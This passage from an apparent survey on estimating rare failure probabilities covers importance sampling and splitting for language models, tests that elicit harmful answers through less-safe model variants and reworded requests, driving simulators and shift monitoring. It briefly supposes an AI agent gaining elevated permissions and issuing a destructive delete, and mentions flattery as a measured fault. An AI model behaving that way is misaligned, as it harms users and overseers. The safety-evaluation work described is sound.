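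Gradients have also become more useful for importance sampling around the most likely failure. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) match the proposal to the shape of the boundary, as GeoIS does, so the error per draw shrinks as failures get rarer. They demonstrate this on a problem with 4,000 random inputs and probabilities as low as 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. The method requires a smooth boundary and a single dominating failure, and otherwise they recommend methods like splitting.

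It is hard to say how neural bridge sampling compares with its successors. Helal and Elvira did not test against it, and their test problems are mathematical formulas, not simulators or networks. *SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating how often noise changes an MNIST classifier's prediction, uses splitting as its baseline and leaves out flow-based samplers on the grounds that they solve the different problem of designing proposals. Sinha and colleagues tested neural bridge sampling on controllers, rockets and game-playing agents with at most 100 random inputs, about an eighth of the number of pixels in an MNIST digit.

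## How is it done for language models?

A language model that always outputs the highest-scoring token is a classifier with one class per token in its vocabulary. The models Wu and Hilton tested choose among 48,262 tokens. The model outputs an unwanted token t when t's margin is negative, so the probability that it outputs t on random input text is p_γ at γ = 0. Wu and Hilton call the task of computing this probability low-probability estimation.

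### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers (the type of network behind most current language models), with one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal digits, English words in random order and Python code that starts with "if". The inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long, and each token is drawn independently.

To get reference values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution and counted how often each token had the highest score. They then picked up to 256 tokens per distribution with frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each estimator about 65,536 runs. With that many runs of naive Monte Carlo, a token of probability 10⁻⁵ has a 48% chance of appearing at least once, and a token of probability 10⁻⁹ has a 0.007% chance.

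### Importance sampling over text

Wu and Hilton's simpler importance sampler, independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS), changes the probability of each input token separately. The gradient of t's score gives a rough prediction of how much that score would change if a different token were at a given position. As in the toy case, the proposal is an exponential tilt. It multiplies the token's probability under P0 by e^(s/T), where s is the average predicted change and T is a tuning constant, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

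Suppose a word has a 1% probability at some position and an s of 2, every other word there has an s of 0, and T is 1. The proposal then gives the word a probability of 6.9%. Choosing that word contributes a factor of 0.14 to the input's weight, and choosing any other word contributes a factor of 1.06. The full weight is the product of these factors over all positions.

ITGIS computes the predicted changes by averaging over inputs, and it samples those inputs from a proposal that depends on the predicted changes. It therefore works in 256 batches of 256 inputs and updates the proposal after each batch.

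ITGIS samples each token position independently, so it cannot represent combinations of tokens. For example, if t's score is high only when the last two tokens are identical, ITGIS cannot favour matching pairs in general. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) handles this by scoring the whole input. Its proposal density is proportional to p₀(x) × e^(score of t / T). MHIS cannot sample from this density directly, so it takes a random walk through texts. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change. It uses the same samples to estimate the density's normalising constant. Wu and Hilton found that most of the error in MHIS came from steps other than this estimate.

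Both samplers favor inputs that give t a high score, but t is the top token only if its score is higher than every other token's. An input that raises all the scores equally becomes more common in the proposal distribution without being any closer to a failure.

### Estimating failures without finding any

An importance sampler can give a non-zero estimate only if it finds an input that makes the model output t. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed so that nobody can work back from it to the input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random immediately gives a good estimate of its probability.

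Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) instead estimates the probability from the model's activations. An activation is the 512 numbers that these models compute from an input and then multiply by fixed weights to get the scores. QLD runs the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. The first part is the activation's position along the direction that leads most directly from a typical activation to one where t gets the highest score, and the second is everything else. QLD then combines every first part with every second part and reports the fraction of these 4.3 billion artificial activations in which t gets the highest score. Sorting the first parts lets it count them without checking every pair.

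In a version of the toy case, let X = (A + B)/√2, where A and B are independent standard normal numbers, so X is still standard normal. From 65,536 draws of A and B, QLD would form 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 1,230 fail on average. These failures are not independent, because each value of A appears in 65,536 pairs, so the estimate has a relative error of about 55%. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 11 million draws to match that. Recombining would not help if the margin depended on A alone.

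QLD assumes that A and B are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. If A and B never take extreme values together, the artificial pairs contain failures that no real input produces, and the estimate is too high. If their extreme values tend to coincide, the estimate is too low. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of the importance samplers. They attribute this to the independence assumption.

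Each estimator's score is its Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Estimator | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
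| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

All three methods are better than a constant estimate, but none is precise. An estimate that is 11 times too high or 3.9 times too low has a loss of 1.5. MHIS is clearly the best on the four-layer model, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models depending more on interactions between tokens. The average losses combine very different results for different kinds of text. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 and ITGIS 2.30 on one type of structured prompt, while on Spanish text their losses were 2.19 and 1.66.

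### Splitting on activations

Splitting needs small random moves, which text doesn't allow, so Parulekar and Liu apply it to the activations instead. Their method, gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS), starts with activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs and transforms them so that the 512 coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It needs a density for these activations to decide which moves to accept, so it assumes that each coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution.

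GA-AMLS runs 2,000 samples, keeps the 40% with the lowest margins at each stage and gives every sample 900 moves per stage. Each move combines a random step with a step up the gradient of the fitted density. The gradient step pulls samples back towards typical activations, while the falling margin threshold brings them closer to failure. Checking a move requires only the last step of the model, so it takes much less compute than a full run. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 stages, or roughly 40 million checks. Per token, GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and three to seven times as long as the importance samplers.

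GA-AMLS estimates the probability of failure under the fitted density, which may not match the activations that real inputs produce. If the toy classifier's X were one of these coordinates, the Student-t distribution would put the probability of X < −5 at 2.05 × 10⁻³, about 7,000 times too high, even if the sampling worked perfectly. A real margin depends on many coordinates, so the error there can be smaller or make the estimate too low.

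Parulekar and Liu tested how the choice of density affected estimates for 12 tokens on the hexadecimal inputs. With a normal density, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 8% for the Student-t density they chose and none for an even heavier-tailed one. The choice made little difference on the two other kinds of text in this test.

Repeating the run doesn't reveal such errors. With five GA-AMLS runs per token, the typical spread between runs was at most 0.1 orders of magnitude, while the error had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude across tokens. The samples' scores became almost independent within tens of moves, so the fitted density is a more likely cause of the errors than slow mixing.

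### How should one score an estimate of zero?

The importance samplers often find no failures, so their estimate is zero. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first transformed each method's outputs with a fitted curve that turns zeros into small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu object that fitting this curve requires the true probabilities, which a real tester doesn't have.

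Their alternative is the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. With p as the true probability and p̂ as the estimate, the loss is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The integral adds up the distance from the truth at each point t between p and p̂, and gives more weight to points near zero. The factor in front makes a given relative error count about equally for common and rare events. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p̂ is zero. The setting α controls how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 1.5, they count equally. At α = 2 with ε = 0, the formula is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. An optional extra factor gives rarer events more weight. These are the values with ε = 0:

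| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

An estimate of zero has roughly the same loss as an estimate of ε. In the α = 1.5 comparison, ε is 3.5 × 10⁻¹², so an estimate of zero has a loss of about 30 for an event of probability 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 for an event of probability 10⁻⁵. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the order of QLD and GA-AMLS hardly changed, but the losses of the methods that often return zero changed a lot.

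The order of the methods depends on α. The table gives the average losses on Wu and Hilton's test.

| Estimator | 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 1 layer, α = 2 | 2 layers, α = 2 | 4 layers, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 84,000 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,000 | 860 |
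| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,500 |

With equal penalties, GA-AMLS clearly beats QLD on two models and roughly ties with it on the third. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD wins on all three because it tends to estimate too high and rarely gets the larger penalty. The two importance samplers have the highest losses in every column, although they came first in Wu and Hilton's ranking. The main reason is that Parulekar and Liu score the raw outputs, including zeros, and at α = 2 a single zero for an event of probability 10⁻⁵ adds over 100,000 to the average loss over 256 tokens. They also corrected an error in the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

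These are large losses. At α = 1.5, a tester who ignored the model and guessed 10⁻⁷ for every token would have a loss of at most 16.2, since every true value lies within a factor of 100 of the guess. That is below the average of every method in the table. At α = 2, always guessing 10⁻⁵ would give a loss of at most 8.2. These guesses work only because every token in the test has a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which a real tester couldn't know. Even so, the errors in the raw estimates are large enough to cancel out the information they provide about which tokens are rarer. Wu and Hilton's fitted versions did beat a constant, so the estimates do contain that information, but extracting it requires some events with known probabilities.

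Parulekar and Liu suggest α between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risks and 1.5 for neutral comparisons of methods. A higher α makes sense for audits because a developer who releases a model based on an estimate 1,000 times too low is worse off than one who delays because of an estimate 1,000 times too high. But a high α also favors methods that always overestimate the risk.

### Random answers to a fixed prompt

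For a fixed prompt and random answers, the number to estimate is the elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests, sampling 10,000 answers to each. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, 27.1% for Phi-4 and 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. When the models always chose the most likely token, the share was 16.6% for Llama-3.2-1B and 1.0% for Phi-4. It was 1.6% for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, although they differed by about ten points after 10,000 answers.

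Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is slow, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from a less safe variant of the same model, which gives harmful answers more often, and weight each answer by a product of probability ratios, one per token.

Long answers make this product unstable. If the logarithm of each token's ratio typically varies by 0.05, independently of the other tokens, the relative variance from the weights is about 0.65 for a 200-token answer. If the logarithm varies by 0.2, the relative variance rises to about 3,000. The variant therefore has to stay close to the original while failing much more often. Angell and colleagues blend the two models to limit the weights, and choose the settings with the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests.

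Their estimates from 1,000 of the variant's answers generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, they report matching ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. They also tested two other faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for the rarer fault.

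The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often rose or fell by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 0.19 in the worst of the 25 rewordings, and Llama-3.1-8B's went from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but ordinary sampling on the worst rewordings did produce harmful answers quickly. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely to another user's version of the same question.

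They then used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the fraction of requests with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were close, but if they split the collection by wording rather than by request, almost every request had some wordings in both parts, which makes prediction easier than for new requests.

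### Training the proposal

For events much rarer than 10⁻⁴, a slightly less safe variant may still fail too rarely to be useful. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) search for a better variant by training. They keep the prompt fixed, and the event can be any yes-or-no property of the output.

Their starting point is a formula that splits the relative variance of one draw into two parts:

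(1 − r)/r + χ²/r

Here r is the chance that the variant produces the event, and χ² is a chi-squared divergence that measures how unevenly the variant covers the different ways the event can happen. In the toy case with the normal proposal at −5, r is 0.5 and the relative variance is 5.7. The safe draws contribute 1 to this variance, and the unequal weights contribute 4.7.

Training therefore has to make the event common without favouring some versions of it too strongly. At each step, Yang and colleagues draw a batch of outputs from the current variant and increase the average of

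S − λR.

S is a substitute signal that rises as outputs get closer to the event. Training needs it because the event almost never occurs at first and so provides no signal to learn from. R is a penalty for departing from the original model, and λ sets its strength. The method adjusts λ during training according to the effective sample size, increasing it when a few weights start to dominate.

R doesn't measure χ² directly because χ² depends mostly on failures that the variant rarely produces, and a batch usually contains none of them. An estimate of χ² from a batch is therefore lowest when coverage is worst. The same problem affected the two-sided toy case. Yang and colleagues instead penalise a KL divergence averaged over the variant's own outputs, which can be estimated from a batch.

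The penalty can't recover kinds of failure that S misses. Suppose the event is that an AI agent gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A signal that rewards any delete command wastes some samples on attempts without the permissions. A signal that misses a common route to the event is more harmful, because that route becomes rare in the variant and outputs that follow it get very large weights.

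The method was tested on over 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The most reliable reference values were in the setting that concerns whether particular tokens appear in the output. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ in that setting, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive Monte Carlo, including the computation spent on training.

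A method can need far fewer samples than naive sampling and still give inaccurate estimates. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates fell within 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) of the truth on average for events with probability below 10⁻⁷. An event with a true probability of 10⁻⁸ could get an estimate anywhere from 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-100-million risk from a one-in-100,000 risk, but not to show whether a safety update halved the risk.

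### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

Logit path extrapolation, another method from 2026, does not use weights. It blends the token scores of the original model with those of a less safe variant and measures how often the blend complies with a harmful request. It repeats this for several blends, starting where compliance is common and moving towards the original model. On the prompts tested, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly along a straight line once the rate was below 50%. The method extends this line to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

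The test used harmful prompts that Qwen 3 4B never complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to separate those it complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. Logit path extrapolation did this as well as naive sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. The test showed this saving for ranking the prompts, but didn't show that the estimated probabilities are equally accurate. The method also beat importance sampling, but the importance sampler used the less safe variant without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important.

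No theory explains why the line should be straight, and in the toy case it isn't. Suppose the less safe variant has a mean X of −5, so that it fails half the time. Blending the logarithms of the two densities moves the mean in proportion to the blend. Blends that are 40% and 60% original then fail as often as the toy classifier does at γ = 3 and γ = 2, respectively, so the line through them again overestimates the original model's failure rate by a factor of about 17.

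The error can also go the other way if the variant and the original fail in different ways. Suppose the original model gives one kind of harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁷ and another kind with probability 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the variant makes only the first kind more common. The blends show mostly the first kind, so the line gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁷, 21 times below the true total.

### How far can the reference values be checked?

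We can know an estimator's accuracy only as well as we know the reference values it is tested against. In three of the tests, those values came from counting failures in a large sample, so their limits are easy to calculate.

| Test | Size of the reference sample | Probability with 100 expected failures | Probability with one expected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu | 4.3 billion inputs | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
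| Logit path extrapolation | 100,000 answers per prompt | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Angell and colleagues | 10,000 answers per request | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |

Even the largest sample is expected to contain only about four failures for a token of probability 10⁻⁹, the bottom of its range, so the reference has a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu repeated their comparison without the tokens that had the fewest counts, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model with equal penalties. Its advantage was concentrated in the rarer tokens, and on the two larger models QLD was better for tokens with more than 2,000 counts.

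Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference value was zero, which distorts the comparison for the lowest probabilities. If a request has a 10⁻⁵ probability of getting a harmful answer, its 10,000 reference answers include a harmful one less than 10% of the time. When they do, the reference value is at least 10⁻⁴, or ten times the true probability, so a correct estimate would look like an underestimate.

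Yang and colleagues designed their events to let them estimate reference values down to 10⁻⁹ independently of their method. They criticise earlier work for relying on references with few failures or on other models as graders. But checking whether a particular token appears in an output is far simpler than judging whether an answer is harmful, so a method that succeeds on the first task may not succeed on the second.

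The lowest estimates are too small to check by ordinary sampling. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimate that Phi-4 gives a harmful answer with probability 5.0 × 10⁻¹², so seeing one failure would take about 200 billion ordinary answers. The estimate could be far too low if the less safe variant rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 is most likely to give. Finding no failures in 10,000 ordinary answers would not rule this out.

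## What if deployment inputs differ from the reference distribution?

Even an exact estimate of p_γ can misstate the risk in deployment, because it measures failures under P0 and deployment inputs may follow a different distribution. If testers know how the two distributions differ, they can often correct the estimate without running the classifier again. Otherwise, they have to monitor inputs and scores during deployment, which can reveal some dangerous shifts within a hundred inputs but cannot reveal others at all.

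### Where P0 comes from

Some testers choose P0 themselves. Webb and colleagues, for example, added independent, uniform noise to each pixel of an image. They therefore knew the distribution exactly, but real disturbances may not resemble it. Rain or a smeared lens changes many neighbouring pixels together, which independent noise almost never does.

Recorded inputs are real, but they come from one time and place. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites a study that followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The accuracy of published classifiers dropped by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by more than 11% on the new ImageNet test set, and their error rates rose by 50% to 100%.

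When each input is a whole drive through traffic, recordings rarely contain the dangerous moments, so testers fit a model to the recordings and simulate new drives. *TeraSim* (2025) argues that using a list of hand-written scenarios instead gives unreliable crash rates, because the list doesn't reflect how often each situation occurs on real roads.

### A model of drivers on Interstate 80

O'Kelly and colleagues fitted their P0 to recordings of highway traffic published by the US Department of Transportation. They used generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains one neural network to drive a simulated car and another to distinguish its actions from recorded human ones. The driving network is rewarded when the other classifies its actions as real data. Training a network only to predict each recorded action is simpler, but such networks do badly in situations missing from the recordings.

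A single trained network represents one way of driving. To get a distribution of driving behavior, O'Kelly and colleagues trained several networks and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the last layer. Each simulation draws a new set of weights from this distribution, which determines how the other cars behave. O'Kelly and colleagues chose the distributions of the starting positions, directions and speeds themselves.

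In the simulation, the system under test shares about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California with five other cars. A run counts as a failure if the time to collision, measured from the centre of the car, falls to or below the threshold. The researchers tested one system that relies mainly on lidar (laser distance sensing) and one that also uses camera images. The table gives some of their estimates with standard errors.

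| System and threshold | Naive Monte Carlo | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar, 0.14 s | (1.2 ± 0.3) × 10⁻⁵ | (2.0 ± 0.9) × 10⁻⁵ |
| Lidar, 0.19 s | (1.33 ± 0.03) × 10⁻³ | (1.08 ± 0.10) × 10⁻³ |
| Camera, 0.22 s | (1.1 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁴ | (0.6 ± 0.2) × 10⁻⁴ |
| Camera, 0.24 s | (4.3 ± 0.9) × 10⁻⁴ | (1.9 ± 0.3) × 10⁻⁴ |

The importance sampling proposal made accidents more common by boxing in the tested car and speeding up the cars behind it by 20%. For the lidar system, naive Monte Carlo used 1.3 million runs and importance sampling used 100,000. For the camera system, both used 50,000. At the lower threshold for each system, the two methods agree within their errors. At 0.19 and 0.24 seconds, the importance sampling estimate is lower by about 2.5 standard errors, so the proposal may have missed some failures.

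The agreement between the columns is evidence that the sampling works, but not that the traffic model is accurate, because both columns use the same P0. Earlier work found that networks trained this way resemble recorded drivers in their speeds, lane changes, hard braking and collision rates. But the recordings show human drivers around other human drivers, and O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that such data can't show how people drive around an autonomous car.

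The OpenPilot study by Norden and colleagues, which used the same framework for modelling drivers, estimated one failure per 1,250 simulated miles. OpenPilot had already driven more than 10 million miles on public highways, which at that rate would have produced about 8,000 failures, yet Norden and colleagues noted a lack of publicly discussed incidents. This comparison is rough and doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because human drivers supervise OpenPilot and can take over, most equipped cars have a radar that the simulator lacked, and the failure count included near misses. But the simulated rate is clearly not the accident rate of OpenPilot in use. Norden and colleagues describe building and validating P0 as an open research question.

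### The tail of a fitted model

A fitted P0 is least reliable where failures happen, because training mainly matches a model to common inputs, and rare events have little influence on the fit. *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (2026) makes this point about generative models, which learn a distribution from examples and then produce new samples.

Suppose a model of X for the toy classifier, whose margin is 5 + X, gives the failures (X below −5) a tenth of their true probability and is otherwise accurate. Its KL divergence from the truth is 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats. Fitting even one parameter to a million records typically leaves an error of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats, so we can't tell from the records that the estimated failure probability is ten times too low.

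Assuming the wrong shape for the distribution can cause larger errors. Suppose 99% of inputs follow the standard normal distribution and 1% follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 2. A thousand records contain on average 4.0 values outside −3 to 3, compared with 2.7 if all inputs were standard normal, so a tester would hardly notice the difference. A single normal distribution fitted to the records gives a failure probability of about 4.2 × 10⁻⁷. The true value is 6.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 150 times as high.

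A reference distribution can also misstate how often dangerous conditions occur together. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) criticises driving simulators for almost always varying physical conditions independently. Suppose slippery roads, late braking and poor visibility each occur in 1% of drives. If they are independent, all three occur together in one drive in a million. But if they occur only in rain, which falls in 5% of drives, and each then has an independent 20% chance, all three occur together in one drive in 2,500. A simulator that varies them independently would match the frequency of each condition but make the combination 400 times too rare.

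More flexible models do not solve the problem. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) argue in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that regions without data provide no information, so any guarantee about them needs extra assumptions. They recommend the generalised Pareto tail described earlier as a mild assumption. *Radial Tail Repair* (2026) applies extreme value theory to models that are already trained, changing how often and how strongly extremes occur while leaving the rest of the distribution alone. The accuracy of this repair depends on the assumption about the tail.

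### Correcting the estimate for a known shift

Let p₁ be the density of inputs in use and r(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x) the density ratio. If the shift changes only which inputs arrive, the same inputs fail as before, and the new failure probability is

∫ p₁(x) dx = ∫ r(x) p₀(x) dx,

where both integrals run over the failing inputs. Dividing p₀ by p_γ gives the density of failures under P0, so the second integral is p_γ times an average over those failures:

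new failure probability = p_γ × (average of r(x) over failures under P0).

A tester who has an estimate of p_γ and a stored collection of failures can compute the failure probability under the deployment distribution without using the safe inputs or running the classifier. Failures from splitting can be averaged with equal weights, but failures from importance sampling have to keep their importance weights.

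Suppose the mean of X in the toy case moves from 0 to −1, so r(x) = e^(−x − 1/2), and the stored failures are −5.05, −5.1, −5.2 and −5.3. Their ratios are 95, 99, 110 and 122, which average 106. Multiplying this average by the reference failure probability, 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, gives 3.05 × 10⁻⁵, close to the true value of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

The table repeats this for other shifts. The last column gives the number of stored failures needed to keep the error of the average ratio to 10%, ignoring any error in p_γ.

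| Mean of X moves from 0 to | Failure probability multiplied by | New failure probability | Stored failures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 |
| −0.1 | 1.7 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| −1 | 110 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 |
| −3 | 79,000 | 0.023 | 280 |
| −5 | 1.7 million | 0.5 | 8.3 million |

A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation is hard to notice but raises the failure rate by 70%. The method becomes inaccurate for large shifts because the stored failures lie just below −5, while many of the new ones lie much lower. The inaccuracy matters little in practice, since a tester can measure a failure rate of 0.023 or 0.5 with a few thousand ordinary samples from the new distribution.

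When the shift only changes how common certain groups of inputs are, every input in a group has the same ratio. In the earlier example, where the share of night images rose from 50% to 90%, the ratio was 1.8 for night images and 0.2 for day images. If 90 of 100 stored failures were night images, the failure probability rises by a factor of 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64. If all 100 were day images, it falls to a fifth of its original value.

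Engineers use the same identity to compare designs. *A Derivative-Free Trust-Region Algorithm for Reliability-Based Optimization* (Gao and Li, 2015) searches for the cheapest beam that is strong enough when manufacturing makes its width and height vary randomly around the chosen values. Choosing a slightly wider beam shifts the distribution of widths, so Gao and Li reweighted old samples instead of drawing new ones. In one setting, this cut the average number of full failure estimates from 620 to 49, with almost the same final accuracy. They accepted a failure probability of 0.1, so failures were common in their samples.

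### When reweighting fails

Reweighting can't account for inputs that have probability zero under P0, just as importance sampling can't account for failures that its proposal never produces. O'Kelly and colleagues drew starting speeds between 10 and 20 metres per second, so their stored failures can't include a car that starts at 25. Similarly, the proof for the verified MountainCar controller covered only cars that start at rest.

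A positive but tiny reference density causes the same problem. Suppose the toy classifier also fails when X is above 7, which has a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹² under P0. A hundred stored failures will almost certainly all lie below −5. If the mean of X then moves to 3, reweighting these failures gives an estimate of 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, but the true failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The estimate would look precise despite being too low by a factor of 50 billion.

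The density ratio may be impossible to find. In the toy case, a tester who knows that only the mean has changed can estimate the new mean to within about 0.1 from 100 deployment inputs. If the mean has shifted to −1, that error typically makes the estimated failure probability wrong by a factor of 1.5. Real shifts rarely have such a simple form.

A common approach is to train a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and convert its output into a ratio. But in the toy example, samples of 10,000 inputs from each distribution would contain on average only 0.003 old inputs and 0.3 new ones below −5, so the second classifier would have to extrapolate in the region where the ratio matters. Cauchois and colleagues note that the ratio is hard to know when inputs have many dimensions. Language is an extreme case, because rewording a request can change a model's failure probability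 by orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how often users will choose each wording.

Even a small shift can matter in ordinary data. Cauchois and colleagues took nine standard data sets and built prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. They reweighted the test data by an exponential tilt along the direction in which the inputs varied most, which is the same kind of change as moving the mean of X. Even for small tilts, the intervals often contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and sometimes far less.

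Finally, the identity assumes that the same inputs fail before and after the shift, so it no longer holds if the correct answers change. Gao and Li make the equivalent point about designs that change the failure condition. Suppose a new rule changes the correct label for every X above 2, and the toy classifier keeps giving the old label. The failure probability rises to 2.3%, but the stored failures below −5 include none of the new ones.

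The tester can handle such a change by storing safe outcomes too and grading them again. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler that makes this possible for answers to a fixed prompt. The sampler writes many answers in parallel and pauses at set points to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies answers in rare, risky groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

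Every token comes from the original model, so the weighted answers represent both harmless and harmful behaviour. If a developer later redefines what counts as a failure, the same answers still give an estimate that is right on average, whereas a proposal trained to produce the old kind of failure may never produce the new kind. But the estimate can be very noisy if the new failures were common only in the groups where the sampler dropped answers.

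### Monitoring the margin in use

Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between P0 and the real environment can make people overconfident in a system, and they suggest anomaly detection after deployment. For a classifier, a monitor can measure only the top class's lead over the runner-up, because computing the margin requires the correct label, which arrives late or never in use.

A shift can be detected from the lead long before any failure occurs. When the mean of X moves from 0 to −1, the average lead falls from 5 to 4. Over 100 inputs the average has a standard error of 0.1, so the drop is easy to detect, even though the classifier still fails only about once in 32,000 inputs after the shift. Tracking how often the lead is small gives information closer to the tail. Leads below 2 become 17 times as common, rising from about 1.35 to 23 per thousand inputs.

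*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a monitor of this kind on four classifiers that flag harmful prompts. The monitor measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the last 100 scores and a reference set. In 86.8% of runs, it raised an alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. Detection took about 40 steps on average. The test was fairly easy, because most of the shifted prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were benign. On mixed real traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent until the researchers recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic.

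An alarm of this kind shows that the scores changed, but the change may be harmless. The monitor responds as strongly when the mean of X moves to 1 as when it moves to −1, although the move to 1 reduces the failure probability by a factor of 290. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore defines a harmful shift as one that raises the expected loss too far above its level under P0.

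Many methods estimate the effect of distribution shift on accuracy without labels by using the classifier's confidence, the softmax probability of its top class. If the classifier is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, and likewise at every other level, its average confidence equals its accuracy. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that average confidence can predict accuracy on shifted data without labels, but that uncertainty estimates get worse under shift, when people need them most.

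Even a useful estimate of accuracy can be a poor guide to rare failures. If the toy classifier had only one rival class, its average confidence would imply an error rate of 1.1% before the shift to −1 and 2.8% after it. The shift multiplies the implied rate by 2.6 but the true rate by 110. Both implied rates are also far too high, whereas they would be too low if the classifier were overconfident.

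Recent methods are meant to improve confidence-based estimates. *ALSA* (2025) uses the raw scores because the softmax hides differences in their size. For instance, the softmax turns leads of 10 and 15 into probabilities that both exceed 99.99%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) corrects the confidence separately for each class because earlier methods do badly when some classes are rare, as in medical images. These methods estimate accuracy and similar averages, so their success at that is weak evidence that they can estimate a failure rate of one in a million.

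*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, reports a harmful shift only when two signals are both high. One measures how much the distribution has changed, and the other estimates the harm from the model's confidence. The second signal removes some false alarms, but a low value can mean either that the shift is harmless or that the confidence is badly wrong. The study describes harm without a detectable shift as possible in theory but rare in practice.

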